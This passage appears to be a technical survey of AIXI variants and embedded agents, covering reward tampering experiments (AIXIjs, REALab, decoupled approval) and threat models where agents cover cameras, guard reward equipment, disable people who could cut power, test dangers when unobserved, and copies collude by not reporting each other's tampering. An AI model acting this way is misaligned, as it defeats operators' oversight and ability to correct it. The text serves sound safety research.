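They also proved that random behaviour can help. Suppose an agent has two possible actions. From the third step on, the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its second one. Otherwise it gives 0 and resets the agent's memory to what it was at the second step. A deterministic agent such as AIXI makes the same choice whenever it has the same memory, so it would get 0 forever, while an agent that flips a coin would average 0.5.

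Operators could use this weakness. If AIXI held a sheet of paper in front of the camera and discovered that its reward changed, they could restore its memory from just before the test. They would also have to change something else, or AIXI would repeat the test. AIXI cannot plan against this because it assumes its history can only grow. An agent that knew its memory was at risk could plan to protect it, but Orseau and Ring note that it could control its memory only by controlling the environment.

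### The anvil problem

In Bensinger's best-known example, people run AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer, reward it for scientific exploration and let it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem. An agent that cannot model its own destruction may fail to protect itself, so it might be destroyed before it can seize control of its reward.

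Some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts, and AIXI values this the same as a reward of zero forever. Bensinger therefore goes too far when he says that AIXI cannot consider its own death because its hypotheses never stop producing percepts. His second argument does not depend on this claim. A program that matches the past and then stops when the anvil lands is longer than one that matches the past and continues. AIXI has no evidence to make up for the extra length, because its percepts have never stopped before.

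The extra length makes AIXI assign death a low probability, but the expected loss can still be large if the horizon is long enough. If the clause about stopping adds 20 bits, AIXI gives death a probability of about one in a million. An agent that receives 1 unit of reward per step and has a million steps left then expects to lose about 0.95 units if an anvil hits its computer. With a billion steps left, it expects to lose about 950, which would justify some precautions. If the clause adds 40 bits, the expected loss is less than a thousandth of a unit even with a billion steps left.

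AIXI would also need a reason to pick up the anvil, because it gives up reward for information only when it expects the information to increase its total reward. An agent that has already tampered with its reward and receives the maximum has nothing to gain from the experiment, so it is more likely to ignore a falling anvil than to drop one on itself.

All this is informal. In a post introducing his 2025 work with Hutter, Wyeth explains that the work came about because he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and could not find one.

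### Can lost reward teach caution?

Bensinger's follow-up, *The Problem with AIXI*, is a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests teaching AIXI to be careful by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift an anvil. Its teachers could also let it experience minor damage, for instance by attaching a magnet that slows one of its arms. Xia argues that AIXI is extremely good at generalizing, so after learning about eight dangers it should recognize a ninth.

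Bensinger replies that AIXI would be learning what its teachers consider dangerous, so it would not expect punishment for a danger they had overlooked. Small punishments near a cliff also might not deter an agent that suspects a large reward at the bottom, so the threatened punishment might have to be about as large as all its future reward. The proximal hypothesis applies to punishment too, since AIXI would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. It could then test the cliff when nobody was there.

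A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* describes a case more favourable to AIXI, in which its computation is spread over ten machines in different places and each brings in a tenth of the reward. Whenever a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there. After losing three, AIXI has good evidence for the simple rule that reward is proportional to the number of machines left. This rule predicts zero reward when none are left. A program in which reward returns after the last machine is destroyed needs an extra clause, so AIXI's preference for simplicity favours caution here.

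Xia makes a similar point with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which a simple program could continue down to 0 and then hold at 0. Bensinger answers that an agent's experience before it jumps off a cliff looks nothing like that sequence. Losing machines one by one does resemble it, though. So AIXI may learn to protect its hardware if it can lose the hardware gradually, but it can't learn this from a single computer that either works or doesn't.

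AIXI learns very little from a temporary shutdown. It counts time in steps rather than hours, and no steps pass while its computer is off. If the operators cut the power overnight, its next percept shows that the clock on the wall has jumped, but it has not missed any reward. It can learn only from interruptions that lower its reward while the computer keeps running, such as when the operators take back the button.

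The boundary therefore weakens one part of the argument for seizure, the claim that AIXI would disable people who could cut its power, but not the claims that it would tamper with its reward or defend the camera, the wire and the button. In practice, defending this equipment is hard to separate from defending the computer and its power supply. A fire that destroys the computer probably destroys the wire too, and an agent that locks the door to protect the wire also keeps people away from the power switch.

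Bensinger thinks AIXI would eventually take the reward button and neutralize anyone who might stop it. But he also thinks Cartesian agents are implausible candidates for a dangerous AI, because they wouldn't see how upgrading their hardware could improve their thinking. AIXI already assumes it will plan perfectly, so it would see no use in a faster chip. It could still build other machines as tools, and Bensinger expects it would soon learn not to give them its own blind spot.

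### Partly embedded agents

One can also move parts of the agent into the world a few at a time. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, began with AIXI and drew diagrams of what its actions could influence. They call an agent dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can also affect its rewards, observations or beliefs. The way its designers compute the reward determines what a partially embedded agent has a reason to alter.

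| Reward computed from | What the agent has a reason to alter |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | The reward signal and the reward function |
| The agent's observations | Also the observations and the process that produces them |
| The agent's beliefs | Possibly also the beliefs and the rule that updates them |

The last row matters for Hibbard's proposal to base utility on a model of the world. A cleaning robot that gets reward for believing the room is tidy gains nothing by closing its eyes. But if it can edit its own memory, it might insert that belief. AIXI cannot plan to do this because its beliefs are on the agent's side of the boundary. Majha and colleagues were unsure whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to edit them.

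They tested four of these six kinds of tampering, leaving out the two that involve beliefs. They used AIXIjs, which includes a simple approximation of AIXI, in grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. The agent could look for a dispenser that gave a high reward with some probability, or step on a blue tile. In one version the tile set every later reward to the largest number the software could handle, about $10^{16}$. In the others the tile changed the reward function, the observations or the process that produced them, so that everything looked like the most rewarding square.

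The agent used each kind of tile, as the diagrams predicted. It sometimes failed to use them when its planning was too limited, but used them consistently once the experimenters gave it a long enough horizon. The result is modest because the agent already knew the layout, apart from the dispenser's position, so the experiment mainly tested its planning. The tiles were also part of the environment, where even a dualistic agent can plan to use them. The planner treated a tile as a square followed by higher rewards, whatever the tile changed inside the software.

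### Rewards stored in blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) built a more physical test, *REALab*, set in a three-dimensional world of rooms, doors and apples. Most simulators deliver reward through a separate channel that the agent's actions cannot affect, but *REALab* has no such channel. All feedback, including reward, must pass through a register, an object in the room that the agent can push or carry away.

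A typical register was a pair of blocks that stored a number as the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base block stands at 0 and the supervisor places the second block at 1 to give a reward of 1. If the agent moves the base block to $-5$, the register reads 6. The supervisor keeps placing the second block relative to where the base block originally stood, so a reward of 1 will read as 6 from then on. If the agent instead moves only the second block, the supervisor's next entry corrects the error.

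The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, or to open a door by standing on a sensor and reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Kumar and colleagues describe three agents:

- An ordinary reward learner went straight to the registers and carried them off, ignoring the apples.
- An agent that copied demonstrated actions collected apples and left the registers alone, but scored somewhat lower than its demonstrator.
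- An agent that received advice about the long-term value of each action collected apples until it came close to a register, then picked the register up and carried it.

The third agent maximized the advice at each step separately, so it never planned a trip to the registers, but it tampered with a register when one was within reach.

The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tried to remove the incentive to tamper. Its agent drew two actions independently from the same policy, performed one, asked the supervisor about the other, and learned only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for gathering apples and 0 for moving a block, and that moving the block adds 5 to whatever the register shows. An ordinary learner receives 1 for gathering apples and 5 for moving the block. If the new agent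 performs each action half the time, the extra 5 raises the average answer to either question by 2.5. It then receives an average of 3.5 for gathering apples and 2.5 for moving the block, so gathering apples still scores 1 higher.

In the experiments, these agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The proof requires that tampering shift all answers by the same amount, so it does not cover an agent that can make the answer to one particular question look better. The supervisor also has to judge the long-term effects of each action correctly.

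REALab puts only the feedback in the simulated room. The agent's neural network runs outside the room, so the agent cannot damage its own network. In the apple task, nobody could switch the agent off or take the registers back by force, so the task tested tampering but not seizure of control.

Five years later, Africa and Ting still described practical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. In November 2026, *Satisfied, Not Solving* added an experiment with a reward for relieving an artificial need, whose total had a proven upper limit. The agents learned by PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. In both tasks they relieved the need directly and left the task unsolved, even though solving it was optimal in every setting the experimenters checked. AIXI would tamper only if it expected more reward from tampering than from the task, but these trained agents tampered when it earned them less.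 They went back to the task when relieving the need directly carried a modest penalty.

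## Versions of AIXI that are part of their world

REALab put the reward inside the agent's world but left the agent's own network outside. Several theorists have gone further and put the agent's memory, code or choices inside the world too. Most of these versions change only how the agent forms its expectations, not the quantity it adds up, and that distinction matters for the argument about reward.

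### An agent that its world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presented the first and most radical version, building it in two stages. The first stage is a space-embedded agent, whose memory and code can be rewritten by the environment, although an external machine still runs the code instantly. This agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. In the second stage, the environment replaces the external machine and carries out the agent's computation itself, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides.

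This leaves no separate actions and observations. The agent is a string of bits $\pi_t$ inside the environment, and a model $\rho$ of the environment gives the probability of the next string. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right],$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. AIXI's formula alternates sums with maxima, but this one has only sums, because the agent makes no free choices after it starts running. According to Orseau and Ring, only the programmers, or whatever else sets the initial program, exercise genuine choice.

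Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and $u$ is 1 as long as the heart is intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program avoids them, and it can do so without containing any representation of $u$.

Orseau and Ring do not discuss reward tampering in this paper, and their agent has no reward signal unless $u$ depends on one. Suppose $u$ is the number in a register where operators enter grades. The designers compare three initial programs over 100 steps. An unshielded register has a 1% chance of being destroyed after each step, and it shows 0 while a program is working on it.

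| Initial program | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Does the task for a grade of 0.6 per step | 38.0 |
| Spends 10 steps fixing the register at 1, then idles | 53.8 |
| Spends 20 steps fixing the register at 1 and making it indestructible, then idles | 65.4 |

By their criterion, the designers pick the third program, which tampers and then guards the result. None of the three programs needs information about what the register is for. The designers now compare futures by reward when they select a program, and the comparison leads to the same conclusion. A different $u$ would give a different result. In another of Orseau and Ring's examples, $u$ counts the live cells in the entire grid. That agent has no register to tamper with, but the best program would fill as much of its world with live cells as it could.

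The framework implies little about behaviour until someone specifies $u$ and $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter think it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring note one general limit, which already applies to space-embedded agents. Since the environment can read the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. So no reward learner can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

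### Predicting actions and percepts together

Joint AIXI is a much smaller change, and it still maximizes total reward. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and predict only the percepts, whereas Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as if the same laws produced both. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this agent in 2025 because people had usually assumed, without proof, that embedding AIXI this directly would fail.

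The difference lies in how it weighs its hypotheses. While it considers an action $a$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ is proportional to

$$w_\nu\cdot\nu(\text{history},a),$$

which includes the probability that $\nu$ gave to the agent's own actions. An action is therefore evidence about what kind of world the agent is in. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news.

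This can change whether the agent tampers, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose one step remains, and the agent can either do the task for a reward of 0.6 or cover the camera. Covering the camera gives a reward of 1 if the reward depends on the image and 0 if it doesn't. AIXI gives these two hypotheses equal weight, so it values covering the camera at 0.5 and does the task. Joint AIXI also starts with equal weights, but its hypotheses also predict the agent's own action. Suppose the hypothesis that the reward depends on the image gives a probability of 0.9 to the agent covering the camera, and the other hypothesis gives it 0.1. Conditional on covering the camera, the first hypothesis then has a probability of 0.9, so joint AIXI covers it. If the two predictions were swapped, covering the camera would be worth only 0.1.

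It isn't clear how well joint AIXI learns. AIXI's mixture easily learns an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations, where the reward equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter adapted an earlier result on sequence prediction to show that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn this environment. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero.

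No computer program can generate such a sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's actions don't come from any of its own hypotheses, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them, and Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case. If the agent always chose 1, the sensible action, the history would be an endless row of 1s, and the mixture would learn to predict it. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose its actions in the harmful way.

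If the agent rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. The probability it gives to the actual next percept approaches 1, however the actions are chosen. This result is conjectured not to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

Together, the two results trace the failure to semimeasure loss, the probability that the mixture leaves unassigned. Suppose the mixture gives 0.70 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.29 unassigned. Rescaling turns the 0.70 into 0.986. Because the rescaled predictions converge, the wrong reward's share must become negligible, so only the unassigned probability can keep coming back. If that loss means death, joint AIXI could go on forever assigning a non-negligible probability that this harmless environment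 is about to end.

These results apply only to percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. After years of working without tampering with its reward, joint AIXI might predict its rewards perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it covered the camera.

### Questions that programs can ask about themselves

Giving AIXI's hypotheses more computing power doesn't by itself let them include AIXI, because an agent needs even more computing power to plan with them. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, allow the hypotheses to include the agent that plans with them.

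An oracle is an imaginary device that answers yes-or-no questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. For example, it might answer whether a program will print A with probability above one half. This question looks impossible to answer for a program that queries the oracle about itself, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if it is no, because either definite answer would be false.

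A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. For the contrarian program, it flips a fair coin. The program then prints A with a probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed and there is no contradiction. A program can also find an unknown probability by adjusting the threshold to halve the range with each question, and 20 questions narrow it down to about one part in a million. The program can therefore predict other programs that use the oracle, including copies of itself, without them having to simulate each other.

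Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares gave AIXI's hypotheses access to such an oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, then applied the method to many agents. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that class. Each player then gives the others' real strategies a positive probability, called a grain of truth, and can learn to predict them.

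In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the proof for ordinary Bayesian players, which they say the 2016 work had not fully done. In their games, every player's percept contains an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and each player maximizes its discounted reward. The oracle enlarges the set of worlds an agent can consider, but the agent still maximizes discounted reward. One of the other players could be a human operator, and the game could include a camera that the agent can cover.

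One of their theorems strengthens the argument for tampering. It covers agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. This makes it explore more than AIXI, which may never find out whether covering the camera works because it may consider the test not worth the lost reward. In any computable game, the probability that the Thompson sampling agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response approaches 1 over time, for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

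Suppose the agent can cover the camera at any time for a reward of 1 per step, while the task gives 0.6. A strategy of leaving the camera alone from now on falls 0.4 short of the best response, so the probability that the agent is still following such a strategy must go to zero. The theorem implies that this agent will tamper if tampering yields enough reward and remains possible, although it isn't a theorem about tampering.

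That last condition matters because the theorem compares strategies only from the present on. If the operators permanently cut off the agent's reward after a clumsy early test, every strategy is equally good afterwards, so anything the agent does satisfies the theorem.

The oracle also changes how these agents represent death. AIXI treats the end of its percepts like an endless reward of zero. In reflective AIXI, when a program may stop producing percepts, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible percepts, so no semimeasure loss remains. If the program gives no percept any probability, the oracle can distribute the probability in any way, and the next reward could be 1 as easily as 0. Reflective AIXI therefore has a reason to avoid destruction only if its hypotheses explicitly predict low reward afterwards, or if its oracle happens to assign the missing probability to low rewards.

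Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which gives the agent a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI's main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle.

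Reflective AIXI still plans as though it will choose the best action at every later step. It can consider a world containing an exact copy of itself whose control chip melts, but it cannot expect its own planning to get worse.

### An agent that predicts its own choices

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, dropped that assumption. They wanted to avoid AIXI's exhaustive search, which starts again at every step. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies it might be following. It updates the first on its percepts and the second on its own actions, and then chooses

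$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(\text{history},a).$$

Here $Q$ is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent still optimizes for reward, but only through its choice of the current action.

Suppose ten steps remain and a sheet of paper is within reach for this step only. Working gives a reward of 0.6 per step. Picking up the paper gives no reward this step but lets the agent cover the camera for the other nine, for a reward of 1 per step. AIXI picks up the paper because its total reward would be 9 rather than 6. Self-AIXI also considers how likely it is to cover the camera once it has the paper. If that probability is $p$, and it would otherwise go back to work, the expected total reward from picking up the paper is $9p+5.4(1-p)$, which is more than 6 only if $p$ exceeds $1/6$. With $p=0.1$ it is 5.76, so Self-AIXI keeps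 working.

The agent's model of itself is wrong here. If it picked up the paper, it would cover the camera, because that would get it more reward than working. But it never picks up the paper, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the model.

The result also depends on whether Self-AIXI updates its self-model on the action it is considering. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original article omits this update, and they suspect the omission was unintended. Suppose the self-model contains two policies, a tamperer with a probability of 0.1 and a worker with a probability of 0.9. The tamperer picks up the paper 95% of the time and then covers the camera, while the worker picks it up 5% of the time and never covers anything. Updating on picking up the paper raises the tamperer's probability to about 0.68. The plan is then worth about 7.84, so Self-AIXI picks up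 the paper.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's true policy is among those it considers. The second is that this policy is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that the agent does not perform much worse than usual after an unusual action. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to satisfy the first assumption but left the second open. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second holds for Self-AIXI, except in some exotic classes of environments.

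Kim and Lee removed the second assumption by making the agent occasionally act at random. They proved that the agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable value. As with Thompson sampling, an agent with this guarantee cannot keep ignoring a chance to tamper that remains available and yields high reward. This much exploration is also dangerous for the agent. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents with some strong guarantees of this kind are certain to die.

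In discussing safety, Catt and colleagues list "rational optimization of rewards" among Self-AIXI's favourable properties, although the argument for seizure starts from that same property. Their better argument is that people can examine the self-model separately from the model of the environment. Operators could check how likely the agent thinks it is to cover the camera. In the example with the paper, however, the self-model gives a probability of 0.1 to something the agent would certainly do if it had the chance. A self-model is least reliable for actions the agent has never been able to take. Catt and colleagues add that the advantage disappears if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian mixture.

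### Control as an end in itself

The argument in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that Self-AIXI seeks control for its own sake uses a modified action rule:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left\{Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(\text{history},a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)}\right\}.$$

Here $\pi^*(a)$ is the probability that the optimal policy gives to action $a$, $\zeta(a)$ is the probability that the self-model gives to it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term, with $\lambda=0$ giving the original Self-AIXI. The paper presents this term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the definition by Catt and colleagues doesn't include it, so the result applies at most to a modified version.

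The link to control comes from an equation of the form

$$\text{variational empowerment}=-D+I.$$

$D$ measures how far the self-model is from the optimal policy. $I$ is empowerment in the ordinary sense, which is how much information the agent's actions carry about its future. As the agent learns, $D$ falls to zero and the left side rises. The paper concludes that the agent maximizes empowerment.

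But $I$ does not depend on the self-model, so learning does not increase it. Suppose the agent is in a room where its actions control one bit of what happens next, so that $I=1$. If $D$ falls from 0.5 to 0, variational empowerment rises from 0.5 to 1 because the agent has a better estimate of its control, but it still controls only one bit. The equation gives it no reason to move to another room where it would control three bits.

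The extra term also has the wrong sign when $\lambda$ is positive. Suppose the optimal policy chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the self-model gives that action probability 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the rule subtracts 0.59 from that action's score and adds 1.61 to the score of the only alternative, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. The paper calls $\lambda$ positive in some places and negative in another, but only a negative value has the effect the paper describes.

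Even with the sign corrected, the term pushes the agent towards the policy that earns the most reward, and the paper's appendix states that the term leaves this optimal policy unchanged. If two regions offer the same prospects of reward, an agent that follows or imitates this policy has no reason to prefer the one with more control. The term is therefore weak support for a separate drive towards power.

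### Agents that predict one another

Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead use a single mixture over "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. Such an agent can therefore learn something about other agents from its own behaviour. It predicts its own actions and percepts and then either plans ahead, as AIXI does, or improves one action at a time, as Self-AIXI does. With reflective oracles, the agents can form consistent predictions of one another. Genewein and colleagues say this framework addresses AIXI's inability to see itself as part of its world or to consider other AIXI agents there.

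The best illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. In ordinary game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it thinks the two choices will match with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.6q$ for cooperating and $0.2q+(1-q)$ for defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 0.71.

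The agent cooperates because it expects more reward for itself. The same payoffs could describe two copies assigned to watch each other's cameras, where cooperating means not reporting the other's tampering and defecting means reporting it. Two sufficiently similar agents could both keep quiet without communicating. This would support Cohen's doubt that AI systems would keep one another in check, though nobody has proved that such agents would behave this way in a realistic setting. Similarity could also restrain them. An agent considering seizing the power supply would have to expect its copy to try the same thing, and fighting an equally capable agent would be a poor way to protect its reward signal.

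The paper proves that these agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried, so an agent could reach such an equilibrium without tampering, even where tampering would have yielded more reward.

### The same sum with different predictions

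These versions differ a great deal in how they treat the agent's own choices and hardly at all in what they add up.

| Agent | How it treats its own later actions | What it maximizes | Does it tamper if tampering pays more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Assumes it will choose the best ones | Reward | If it believes tampering pays; no proof that it would find out |
| Reflective AIXI | Assumes it will choose the best ones | Reward | Follows from a theorem for the Thompson-sampling version, while the chance lasts |
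| Self-AIXI | Predicts them from its past actions | Reward | Follows from a theorem for a version that also acts at random, while the chance lasts |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Predicts them along with the rest of its universe | Reward | Plausible if its beliefs favour tampering |
| Space-time embedded agent | The world computes them | Any utility function its designers choose | If the function reads a signal that the agent can alter |

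An agent that understands its own place in the world may well also understand that its reward is only a signal for something else. Under these action rules, though, that knowledge has value only through its effect on reward. It could even make tampering more likely, because an agent that already models its own hardware needs few extra bits to specify the proximal hypothesis. Nobody has worked out how large this effect is for any of these priors.

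Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, is a useful comparison because it has no model of the world or of itself as an object in it. It learns from its past to predict how much reward will follow each action. It usually picks the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random. They proved that it too eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable value, provided that its predictors include the true one. AIQI could therefore learn to keep the camera covered without any idea of what a camera is. The result comes from reward and enough exploration, and doesn't require the agent to know where it ends and the world begins.

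These theorems give less support to the later steps of the seizure argument, in which the agent guards its signal. In principle, guarding can be part of a best response, just as tampering can. But the theorems' guarantees apply only in the long run, and the agent could permanently lose its reward before then. It could neglect its defences, lose its reward for good on the thousandth step and still satisfy the theorem, because no strategy would do better from then on.

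Self-prediction does make one part of the argument more plausible. Suppose a fire would damage only the agent's planning, so that it would choose at random between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. With 500 steps left, AIXI expects to keep choosing well, so it expects no loss from the fire. An agent that can predict its own bad choices expects to lose 250 units of reward, and would give up almost that much to prevent the fire. It could also learn about this danger from experience. If its computer once overheated and its choices got worse, it could use those choices as evidence about itself, which AIXI does not do.

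This gives the agent a reason to protect its computer as well as its reward signal. But nobody has proved that Self-AIXI would learn the lesson. Its convergence theorems assume that every action follows its action rule, and an overheated chip would break that assumption.

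## Computable approximations and trained systems

Like AIXI, Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI cannot run on a real computer. Other designs can, because they consider fewer hypotheses or plan less thoroughly, but the argument that agents seize control of their reward depends on some of the abilities these designs lack.

Hutter's AIXItl is the computable approximation that stays closest to AIXI. It limits the length $l$ and running time $t$ of its programs. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those it has proved never overestimate.

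Even with $l=100$ and $t=10^6$, AIXItl needs about $10^{36}$ steps per turn. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need 40 billion years to choose one action, and each extra bit doubles the time. A hundred bits is about as much information as 12 typed characters, which is far too little for a program that describes a camera and a wire. If someone could run AIXItl with a much larger $l$, it would have the same incentive as AIXI to tamper with its reward. It ranks programs by reward, so it judges a program that covers the camera by the same measure as one that does the task.

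In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) call algorithms like AIXItl impractical in general. They built a much smaller agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on an ordinary workstation.

### Trees instead of programs

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's programs with prediction suffix trees. The agent writes its history as a string of bits. A tree looks at the latest bit, then perhaps at the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. One tree in the paper gives a probability of 0.3 whenever the latest bit is 0 and the one before it is 1. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a leaf has so far seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

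$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

Larger trees start with less weight, just as longer programs do in AIXI. There are 26 trees with a depth of at most 3 and 458,330 with a depth of at most 5. The agent used depths from 32 to 96, which allow far too many trees to go through one by one, so it used context tree weighting, which keeps counts in a single large tree and computes the exact weighted mixture of all the smaller ones. The computation grows only in proportion to the depth.

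The agent also replaces AIXI's exhaustive search with sampling. In its version of Pac-Man, an action and a percept together take 26 bits, so planning four steps ahead would mean considering up to $2^{104}$ futures, or about $2\times10^{31}$. MC-AIXI-CTW instead draws 500 futures from its mixture and tracks which actions led to the most reward. It samples promising actions more often but still tries the others occasionally. With unlimited samples, its estimates would converge to the exact values.

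### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In one of them, a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold is behind another. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door to the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the expected reward for opening the more promising door is $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, the chance of being right rises to about 97%, and the expected reward for opening the door rises to about 6.7. The agent came close to optimal play, so it learned to give up some reward for information. It needed 25,000 steps of experience and 25,000 sampled futures per decision, and each decision took about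 10 seconds.

It also came close to optimal play in noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and five other small games. Pac-Man was the hardest test, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent saw only the walls next to it, whether a ghost or food was in its line of sight, and a few other clues. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

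The agent could choose to give up reward for information only if the benefit arrived within its planning horizon, which was between 2 and 12 steps in these tests. Veness and colleagues therefore made it sometimes act at random, less often as it learned. AIXI does not need random actions, because it works out when an experiment is worthwhile as part of its planning.

### Why the trees cannot describe a reward wire

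If MC-AIXI-CTW controlled the robot with the magic box and the camera, it would model the world with trees that predict the next bit only from recent bits. A tree contains no objects and cannot represent the difference between the number on the box and the number the camera sees. Until something comes between the box and the camera, the distal and proximal hypotheses correspond to the same tree. One of AIXI's programs, by contrast, can simulate the camera, the wire and a sheet of paper, so it can predict how the paper will affect the reward before anyone has tried it.

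The agent therefore has no special reason to run the paper test, since holding up the paper is just one more action whose result it has never seen. But it might hold up the paper at random and learn from the result. If the reward was 1 all three times it did this, the counting formula gives a probability of $3.5/4=0.875$ that the reward will be 1 the next time. If the task gives a reward of 0.6, holding up the paper now looks better. MC-AIXI-CTW can develop a habit of tampering this way, although it could not have planned to in advance.

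It would have great difficulty learning to guard its reward. In Pac-Man, 96 bits cover fewer than four steps of history. If the operators came to remove the paper 100 steps after the agent left a door open, no tree could connect the two events unless the recent percepts still contained some sign of the open door. Even if a tree could connect them, the planner would not look far enough ahead to close the door. The agent also could not wait until it was strong enough to get away with tampering, because its attempts would be random and mostly come early, when people could still stop them.

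These trees cannot represent the agent's death either, because they always divide the full probability among the possible next percepts, leaving no semimeasure loss. Veness and colleagues argue that the agent eventually approaches the best average reward, but their argument covers only worlds where it can recover from every mistake. That excludes permanent shutdown, the main danger a reward-seizing agent would be trying to prevent.

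A better class of hypotheses would reduce some of these limits. Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether an event has ever happened. An agent that could check whether it had left a door open might learn to close it. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect their own agent to handle real images or sound.

### The blue tile

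In a 2016 demonstration from *AIXIjs*, every hypothesis the agent considers already includes a way to tamper with its reward. The agent is in a small maze with the kind of dispenser and blue tile that Majha and colleagues later used. Stepping on the tile raises every later reward to about $10^{16}$. The agent plans with the same sampling method as MC-AIXI-CTW, but its hypotheses are a short list of possible dispenser locations.

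The agent planned six steps ahead. At first it searched for the dispenser as usual, but once the blue tile was within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the maximum reward, so the agent no longer had any incentive to do anything useful.

The agent headed for the tile before stepping on it, so its hypotheses must already have included the tile's effect, and this too was mainly a test of planning. The size of the reward also made the choice very easy. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the tile worked would have added about 9,000 units of expected reward per step, whereas tampering with a reward capped at 1 can gain at most 1 per step. Nothing in the maze could undo the change, so the agent didn't need to protect it.

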